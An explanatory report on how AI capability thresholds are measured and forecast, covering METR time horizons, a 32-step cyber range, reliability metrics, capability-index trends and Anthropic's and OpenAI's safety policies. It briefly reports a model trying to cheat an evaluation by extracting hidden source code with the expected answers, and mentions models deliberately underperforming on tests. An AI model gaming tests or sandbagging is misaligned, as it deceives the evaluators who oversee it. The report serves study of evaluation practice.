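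Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt passes or fails. In a March post on its method, METR (2026) describes how it then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The curve is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

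METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. If success fell exponentially with human time, as it does with the number of steps in a chain, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The real curve is flatter, probably in part because tasks of the same length differ so much. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

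A flatter curve makes the effect of a gain less abrupt. If a model completes a task half the time, doubling the model's horizon raises its success rate on that task to 71% under the chain formula and to about 64% on GPT-5's curve.

The horizons of stronger models are also much less certain. METR published the first three estimates here in January 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

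| Model | 50% horizon, hours | Confidence interval, hours | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 does not settle whether the model could complete a 40-hour task half the time. There is little doubt that it could complete a two-hour task half the time, even though the margin is very uncertain.

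The interval is wide mainly because the suite has too few hard tasks. Only 31 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them, so the other lengths are estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, when METR changed the suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks cuts the horizon from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because of a few research-engineering tasks that the model did unusually well on.

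The shape of the fitted curve also affects the horizon. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, which is better than its real record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. This happened because the curve no longer had to be so flat to fit the failures on easy tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would matter a great deal for a threshold at a fixed number of hours, but much less for a comparison between two models.

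Newer models exceed what this suite can measure. Since May 2026, METR has marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November. But according to its full title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

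### The 32-step cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take an expert more than 10 hours. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public results up to May 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 never finished this range in ten attempts, although its best attempt reached step 28. Claude Mythos Preview then became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10.

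The average number of steps that Claude Mythos Preview completed was only slightly ahead of the earlier trend. The chain formula shows how a modest gain could take a model from never finishing to sometimes finishing. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model with 90% reliability per step would finish 3% of the time and would most likely fail all ten attempts. At 96% reliability, it would finish about 30% of the time. The real steps surely differ in difficulty, so these percentages are only illustrative.

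Ten attempts are also too few to rank the models by how often they finish. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 11% to 60%, and Claude Opus 4.6's ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. One model was the first to finish in its ten attempts, but the true success rates of the three models may be closer together than their counts of 3, 2 and 0 successes imply. All the attempts were on one range, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on a different network.

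The Institute concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, once given network access, can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself. It could not say whether the same was true of well-defended systems, because the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Attackers who can retry freely need only one success, so the 30% success rate for a single attempt matters much more if a failed attempt alerts the defenders. No model had finished the Institute's harder range, Cooling Tower.

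### Succeeding every time

Some uses require a model to succeed every time. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. If a model completes a job 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Raising the success rate to 95% barely changes pass@5, but for a company that runs the job once every weekday, it raises the chance of a week without failures from 33% to 77%.

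Two models with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. A model that always solves 80% of its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 80%, while a model that solves each task 80% of the time has a pass^5 of 33%. The first is much easier to work with once its users have learned which tasks not to give it.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, reformatted the data and made some tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over the release period, but overall reliability rose only a little on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on the general-assistant tasks. Models that could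 solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

These results are easy to overread, because the study measures reliability separately from accuracy. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which a model solves a task, its consistency on that task is

$$(2\hat{p}-1)^2$$

This measure equals 1 if the model always succeeds, but also if it always fails. If a model goes from never solving a task to always solving it, its score doesn't change, although its pass^5 rises from 0% to 100%. If it goes from never solving the task to solving it half the time, its score falls from 1 to 0. The overall reliability score also counts how much a model's costs and the order of its actions vary between runs, which many users won't mind. So models may have become far more dependable at particular jobs even if the overall score is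 flat.

The effect of a gain in reliability depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Going from 90% to 99% saves some time for a programmer who reviews every change, but it may be enough to let a company stop reviewing changes altogether.

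Such high reliability is hard to measure. METR does not publish 99% time horizons because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Extrapolating to 99% is also unreliable. Extending GPT-5's original curve gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, whereas the chain formula gives about 2 minutes from the same 50% horizon.

### Contests

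In a contest, the winner often takes the whole prize, however small its lead. Suppose an attacker's model and a defender's model search the same program for the same flaw. The attacker's model takes 99 minutes on average and the defender's takes 100. If those times never vary, the attacker always finds the flaw first. If each model's chance of success is instead the same from minute to minute, the attacker finds it first only 50.3% of the time. A lead is decisive only when it is large compared with the random variation. The ratio of the lead to that variation also determines the crossing probability.

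Repetition can make a small edge decisive even when each round is mostly luck. A side that wins 51% of independent rounds has a 58% chance of winning most of 101 rounds, and a 98% chance of winning most of 10,001. Such an edge would matter much more in a market where programs trade against each other thousands of times a day than in a single break-in.

Large gains can also cancel out in a contest. If the attacker's and the defender's models both become ten times as fast, one of them will find the flaw sooner, but each is as likely as before to find it first. A benchmark that tests one model at a time would show only that each had improved a lot.

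### Bottlenecks

Progress can also go unnoticed for a long time when a model is weak at one essential part of a job. Suppose a job has two parts and both must succeed. A model succeeds at the first part 20% of the time and at the second 1% of the time, so it completes the job 0.2% of the time. Later versions raise the first part to 80%, but the job still fails more than 99% of the time, and hardly any users notice the improvement. If the next version raises the second part to 90%, the success rate for the job rises to 72%. It would have reached only 18% if the first part had not improved.

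The missing part could be access to a tool, a database or a budget rather than a skill. The leap may then come without any new model, and an evaluation that tests the model without that access won't detect it.

Judgement may be such a bottleneck for research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Scores on tasks that a computer can check continued to rise quickly. METR (2026) reported a similar pattern for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but METR thought it unlikely that the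 model could fully automate AI research and development.

If judgement is what limits these models, a modest improvement in it could have a large effect, because the models already have the coding skills. But the evidence does not establish that. A model with better judgement might run into some other limit, such as the time experiments take.

### Large gains that changed little

A benchmark score can rise a lot without much changing in the world. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, may be an example. The leading scores hardly moved for nearly a year, although models were becoming much more useful to programmers. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks and found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%). A model that solved every task except these would score about 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the faulty tasks.

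*How good is Mythos?* suggests that the model may have memorised some of the solutions, while Anthropic says that memorisation is not the main reason the model improved. Either way, the score was about ten months ahead of the trend on this benchmark, but the analysis estimates that the model's general capability was only one or two months ahead. A reader who saw only the benchmark score would have expected a much bigger change in what the model could do for its users.

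The gap can also come from an employer's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, though they may have come much closer to it than their predecessors did. An employer who needs finished work would benefit little from that improvement, but one who can use a rough draft might already save a good deal of time.

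## Can the crossing of a threshold be forecast?

If a small gain can change an outcome, a developer will want to know when to expect that gain so that it can have safeguards ready beforehand. The usual forecast has two steps. The developer first trains a series of small models and extrapolates their pretraining loss to the larger model it plans to train. It then converts the forecast loss into a success rate on the task, using a curve fitted to earlier models.

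Loss is fairly easy to forecast because it falls smoothly as training compute grows. Most of the difficulty comes from converting loss into task success, a step that *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes as "substantially noisier and less reliable".

### A small error on a steep curve

Forecasters usually assume that the conversion follows a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If $\ell$ is the loss, $\ell_0$ the loss at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ the steepness, the success rate is

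$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(\ell-\ell_0)}}$$

A small error in the loss changes the success rate by about $k\,s(1-s)$ times that error. The factor $s(1-s)$ is largest when $s$ is 50% and close to zero when $s$ is near 0% or 100%. Suppose $\ell_0$ is 1.80, $k$ is 50, and the developer can forecast the loss to within 0.02, or about 1%.

| Forecast loss | Forecast success rate | Range if the loss is off by 0.02 |
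|---|---|---|
| 1.90 | 0.7% | 0.2% to 1.8% |
| 1.80 | 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 1.70 | 99.3% | 98.2% to 99.8% |

The same error matters most in the middle, just as it does when a score is close to a threshold. At 1.80, the developer can't tell whether the model will usually succeed or usually fail.

Even these ranges are too narrow if the curve itself is wrong. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the method assumes that the average loss contains enough information to predict every task and that a logistic curve fits the relationship. On some tasks, performance gets worse as models grow, or gets worse and then recovers, and no logistic curve of this kind can fit either pattern.

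### The record since 2023

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes an early success in forecasting the model's pass rate on a set of coding problems from models that used at most a thousandth of its training compute. OpenAI avoided the steep part of the curve by forecasting the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a power law in compute. But the method works only if small models sometimes solve the problems, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. If every small model fails at a dangerous task, a developer can't use this method to forecast whether a larger one will succeed.

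Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues identified in 2024. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%, so it picks the right answer. A larger model gives the right option 35%, but gives one of the wrong options 40%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

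Also in 2024, Snell and colleagues found a way to get some warning while scores are still flat. They finetuned small models, training them briefly on the task itself. Scores then began to rise at a smaller model size, and using more task data lowered that size further. By extending this pattern back to no finetuning, they could sometimes predict whether a model with four times as much training compute would beat chance. However, a developer's next model may use much more than four times the compute of its last.

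These successes do not show how often forecasts work. Lourie and colleagues looked at many tasks together in 2025 and found that as few as 39% scaled reliably, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). Better metrics remove only some of this irregularity, partly because training runs that differ only in their random seeds can end in separate clusters.

By 2026 it was clearer when these forecasts can be trusted. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if the model's size and architecture change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with nearly identical loss whose task performance differs substantially. The two findings are compatible if differences in training data account for much of that gap in performance. A developer therefore has a reasonable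 basis for a forecast when scaling up a fixed training recipe, but must refit the curve that converts loss to capability after changing the data.

Researchers are also replacing the curve itself. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network to predict task scores from the model's past scores and its loss on individual tokens, rather than from a single average loss. Other researchers measure loss on the task's own answers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that this requires a closed set of answers, which an attack on a computer network doesn't have.

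### What loss leaves out

A pretraining loss also can't reflect anything a model learns later. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of pretraining but does not depend on this later stage. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers set common limits based partly on loss.

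oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the losses of four OpenAI models. They appear here beside the models' scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index, on which higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 143 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 138 |

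GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but their scores are 14 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so someone who forecast capability from loss alone would have ranked it first, but it scores 9 points lower than o3.

If the threshold were a value of the loss, a developer could skip the unreliable conversion and forecast the crossing quite well. But oaoage reports Anthropic's objections that developers can shift the loss by changing the training mix or the test format, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. A loss threshold would be easier to forecast but less closely related to harm.

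### The public capability index

Forecasters can also extend the trend in capability over time, without using loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, makes this possible over several years because it puts old and new models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks.

The method comes from educational testing. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its index score, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

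$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the published results. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score means nothing by itself, but differences between scores can be compared.

Benchmarks differ a lot in how steeply expected scores rise with a model's index. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. An error of 3 points in the index near that difficulty would shift the ARC-AGI forecast by about 16 percentage points and the WeirdML forecast by about 6.

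### Turning a margin error into a date error

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the highest index score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If progress continues at a rate $r$, an error of $\Delta m$ in the margin becomes an error in the crossing date of

$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta m}{r}$$

An error of 3 points in the score therefore shifts the forecast date by about two and a half months. On the earlier trend, when scores rose by only 6 points a year, the same error would have shifted it by six months. For a given error in the score, faster progress makes the date of a crossing more certain but leaves less time to act on the forecast.

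Epoch AI also publishes a 90% prediction range for the score of the next record-setting model, depending on its release date. By this calculation, a record-setting model had a 5% chance of scoring above 165 if it was released in late April 2026, about a 50% chance in late August, and a 95% chance in late November. A forecaster could have been almost sure that a model would cross a threshold of 165 by the end of the year, but unsure in which season.

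The crossing came close to the middle of that range. The highest score in the data of 1 September was 162.5, for Claude Fable 5. Lee then reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by 23 October Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported the same score for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *The Epoch Brief*. This supports the method only mildly, since any date in a seven-month window would have counted as a success.

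It was less clear whether a particular model had crossed 165. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart put it at 166. The difference is small compared with the error in these scores (the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8), and new benchmark results can change the estimate for an old model. But a rule with a threshold at 165 would have treated the model differently depending on which month's figures it used.

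A single index also averages over skills that develop at different rates. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software engineering version. That 6-point gap equals about five months of progress at the general rate. Neither score is much evidence of ability in biology, and a forecast for a biological weapons threshold would need its own trend.

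### When the trend changes

Forecasting a crossing date by dividing the remaining distance by the rate of progress works only if the rate stays the same. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning, extended to June 2026, gives a score of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. The line would not have reached that score until 2029. An error in the rate shifts the forecast date more the further away the threshold is, whereas an error in the starting score shifts it by a fixed amount.

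Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve would have predicted later results from earlier data alone. On three of four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth precisely. Straight and curved lines fitted to the same data may give similar forecasts for next month but very different ones for next year. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because its tight limits on attempts and tools make it unlike the tasks that developers train for.

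A single model can also land far from the trend. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026. The September trend predicted 168 for that date, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend and just inside the top of the range. Some of this lead may come from revisions to the index. Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169, and if the same revisions added 3 points to Claude Fable 5.2, its lead without them was about two and a half months.

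A result at the edge of the range is not strong evidence of a new trend by itself. With seven or eight record-setting models a year, one should exceed the upper limit about every three years even if the trend stays the same. However, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 in the same month, which makes a lucky training run at one company a less likely explanation.

The forecast for a threshold at 180 depends heavily on how Claude Fable 5.2's result is interpreted. If the model was a one-off and the frontier returns to its old trend line, the crossing comes around September 2027. If the lead lasts and progress continues from 174 at the old rate, it comes in April. If the rate has doubled, it comes in late January. All three dates are within a year, but the developer could have anywhere from two to ten months to prepare.

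Claude Mythos Preview was a similar case. In April 2026, it was about 5.8 points above the trend line through Anthropic's earlier models on the company's own version of the index. Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was only about one point above that line. A forecaster who had redrawn the trend through Claude Mythos Preview would have expected far too much of Claude Opus 4.7. But dismissing Claude Mythos Preview as an outlier would have been a mistake in forecasting when a threshold would be crossed, because a single model is enough to cross it.

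### How far can a model move between two tests?

If nobody can forecast the date precisely, developers have to test often enough to catch the crossing. The table gives the expected gain at 14 points a year. It also converts that gain into growth in METR's time horizon, using a rough rule from the index's launch, when Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to one doubling. The last column is for a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI on which the model scored 20% at the first test.

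| Time between tests | Gain in index | Time horizon multiplies by | Score at the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 24% |
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.6 | 34% |
| 6 months | 7 | 2.6 | 52% |
| 12 months | 14 | 7 | 82% |

A developer that tests once a year could find that its model usually fails at one test and that a newer model usually succeeds at the next. On a benchmark where success rates rise as gradually as on WeirdML, the same change, from 20% to 80%, would take about two and a half years.

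Models advance unevenly, though. Among the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, each new record was typically about 2 points above the last, but o1 beat o1-mini by 6 points after three months. Claude Fable 5 scored 4.8 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only 12 days earlier. A developer that tested every three months and assumed steady progress in between could have missed this jump, so each substantially new model needs its own test.

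Developers can allow for movement between tests by preparing safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call the gap a safety buffer, and note that early policies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind relied on one. If the buffer is $b$ points, the measurement error $e$ and the largest likely jump above the trend $j$, the longest safe interval is

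$$T = \frac{b-e-j}{r}$$

A developer with a buffer of 10 points and an error of 3 points can wait six months if it expects no jumps. If it allows for a 6-point jump, like that of Claude Fable 5.2, it has less than four weeks, and it also has to finish the safeguards in that time.

The formula assumes that some measurable skill improves before the dangerous one does. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can guarantee this. Developers often watch for precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear first. But a precursor and the dangerous ability may have a common cause and appear together. In that case, more frequent tests would detect the crossing sooner but give no advance warning.

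Better scaffolding can also raise a model's score between tests without any new training. Barnett and Thiergart report that it raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71% on one test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. Developers therefore need to retest old models when better scaffolding appears.

Tests before release may come too late for risks that arise inside the company. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's December article gives an internal model a score of 186.3 on the company's version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, the internal model is about six months ahead of any public model. It has already crossed any threshold between those two scores, but a forecast based on public models would still put the crossing in the future.

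## How do safety policies define thresholds and allow for measurement error?

Because a forecast may give less notice than it takes to build safeguards, several developers have published rules in advance. Anthropic (2026) calls these rules if-then commitments, meaning that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

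The "if" is usually described in words, and a test score is only indirect evidence that it has been met. For biological weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with automated tests, such as whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work, and OpenAI chooses a benchmark line beforehand. A score above that line means only that the model may be dangerous, so experts weigh it with other evidence to decide whether the model has reached the High capability level. At that level, the model gives novices meaningfully more help in making known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. The risk itself, that attacks become more likely and more frequent, is one step further from the test score.

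The standard error measures only the uncertainty in the model's score, which may be the smallest part of the developer's uncertainty. Suppose the benchmark line is 80 and a model scores 82 with a standard error of 1, so the probability that its true score is above the line is 98%. Suppose experts also think that half of the models above the line have the capability, and a tenth of those below it. The probability that this model has the capability is then 49%. Even if more testing confirmed that its true score is above the line, the probability would rise only to 50%, because the developer would still not know whether the test measures the right thing.

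### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a numerical allowance for error. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The policy required Anthropic to test its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests were supposed to have a sixfold buffer, meaning they would give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level.

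A model just short of the warning at one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. That factor had to cover every error in the tests. The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, the whole sixfold buffer equals about ten months of progress, but the factor of 1.5 equals only about ten weeks.

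The buffer was hard to put into practice. To show that a test has one, a developer must predict what the model could do with six times the effective compute, and the same forecasting problem makes it hard to predict when a model will cross a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found four shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates. One round of tests was three days late. Anthropic also changed test tasks without changing the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because Anthropic had no technique that could predict it with confidence.

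Anthropic judged the risk from the missing buffer to be minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. By August 2026 it was less sure that capabilities would improve smoothly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

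### The duty to rule a capability out

The second version, in October 2024, dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also replaced the tests it had named in advance with a burden of proof on itself, since fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold required.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which is version 2.2, has the fullest account of how this worked. A new model needed comprehensive testing if its effective compute had grown fourfold or if six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. Anthropic then had to make the case that the model was "sufficiently below" each threshold, and the case had four parts:

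- an account of the most likely and most serious ways in which someone could misuse the capability
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- elicitation with the resources of a realistic attacker, on a version of the model without its safety training
- an informal forecast of how much results would improve before the next round of tests

If Anthropic couldn't make the case that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. According to a footnote, this could go on for a long time with models that Anthropic can't show to be close to a threshold but can't clear either. Under another footnote, if a model was found to be barely below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the next test.

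Under this rule, doubt is a reason for caution. In the earlier example with a threshold of 80, the model at 79.5 with a standard error of 1 has a crossing probability of 31%, so Anthropic could hardly have called it sufficiently below the threshold. The model at 70 with a standard error of 5 has a crossing probability of 2%. Whether that is low enough is unclear, because the policy sets no maximum probability for a model to count as "sufficiently" below. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and then had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to oversee the company.

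### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it.

Anthropic's example of this "zone of ambiguity" is biology. Its models pass most of the tests that Anthropic can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that even a clear result would apply to a less powerful model than those available by the time the trial finished.

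In these cases, Anthropic followed its rule and applied the safeguards. That settled its own decision, but the thresholds were also meant to persuade other companies and governments to act when a model crossed one. Being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is a good reason for a company to protect its own model, but a much weaker reason for a government to restrict every company's models.

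The rule also works only while the safeguards are practical. At ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, the company could accept the burden of a false alarm. It had left the higher levels largely undefined, and came to think that some of the protections it had in mind for them might be impossible without help from other companies and governments. It cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft, which describes the highest of its security standards as "currently not possible". If a company must meet a standard whenever there is doubt, but can't, it has to stop whenever there is doubt. Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached those levels, and it also blamed slow government action and an "anti-regulatory political climate".

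### What replaced the fixed levels

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) still has capability thresholds, but each one no longer triggers a fixed list of safeguards. For each threshold, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every leading developer should do. The industry-wide recommendations mostly call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

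There are four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second concerns new kinds of weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace, for a well-funded team, experts who might number only in the hundreds worldwide. The third applies to AI systems with enough access and skill to plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to a later catastrophe. The fourth is automated research, including a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

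Some of these definitions contain numbers, but the numbers are not scores. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It concedes that this is a problem, because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed each threshold. The policy has no general requirement to treat a model as over the threshold when Anthropic can't show otherwise, so caution now depends on how each threshold is worded. The third requires only "plausible" sabotage, so its definition allows for doubt. Anthropic can meet the fourth through expected as well as observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company determined on that basis in November 2026 that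 it had met this threshold. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for known biological and chemical weapons matters less than it did, because it plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones in either case.

Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the sixfold buffer or the fourfold trigger for testing. At the recent pace, the best model's score on Epoch AI's capability index could rise by 7 points between two Risk Reports six months apart. To cover the period between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

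The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose the same risk, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. Outside experts must review a report if its public version leaves out important information and Anthropic has concluded that the model crossed the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model was below that threshold, the review most likely to catch the error would not be required.

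### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each kind of danger. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at Critical opens a new route, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI defines the capability levels mostly in words rather than numbers.

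The *Preparedness Framework* uses numerical thresholds only for automated tests. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a level of performance at which a model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it has not reached the level. Otherwise the group can decide that the model has reached it or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. The group uses "holistic judgment", which includes how far it trusts the tests. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

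OpenAI's framework allows for measurement error mainly by trying to match the most that an attacker could get out of a model. Testers are to use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound and says that it takes this into account, but it doesn't say how large an allowance it makes. It is more specific about models that deliberately underperform on tests, for which it plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to use a conservative upper bound on the results.

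Unlike Anthropic's version 2.2, OpenAI's framework has no rule that an unresolved case counts as crossing a threshold. Under the framework, OpenAI should still start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross, before any formal decision. OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and tightened its security on that basis (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

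That announcement also exposed a gap in the framework. For Critical models, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was moving from fixed levels towards structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that a framework in preparation would require such arguments before major training runs continue.

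### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

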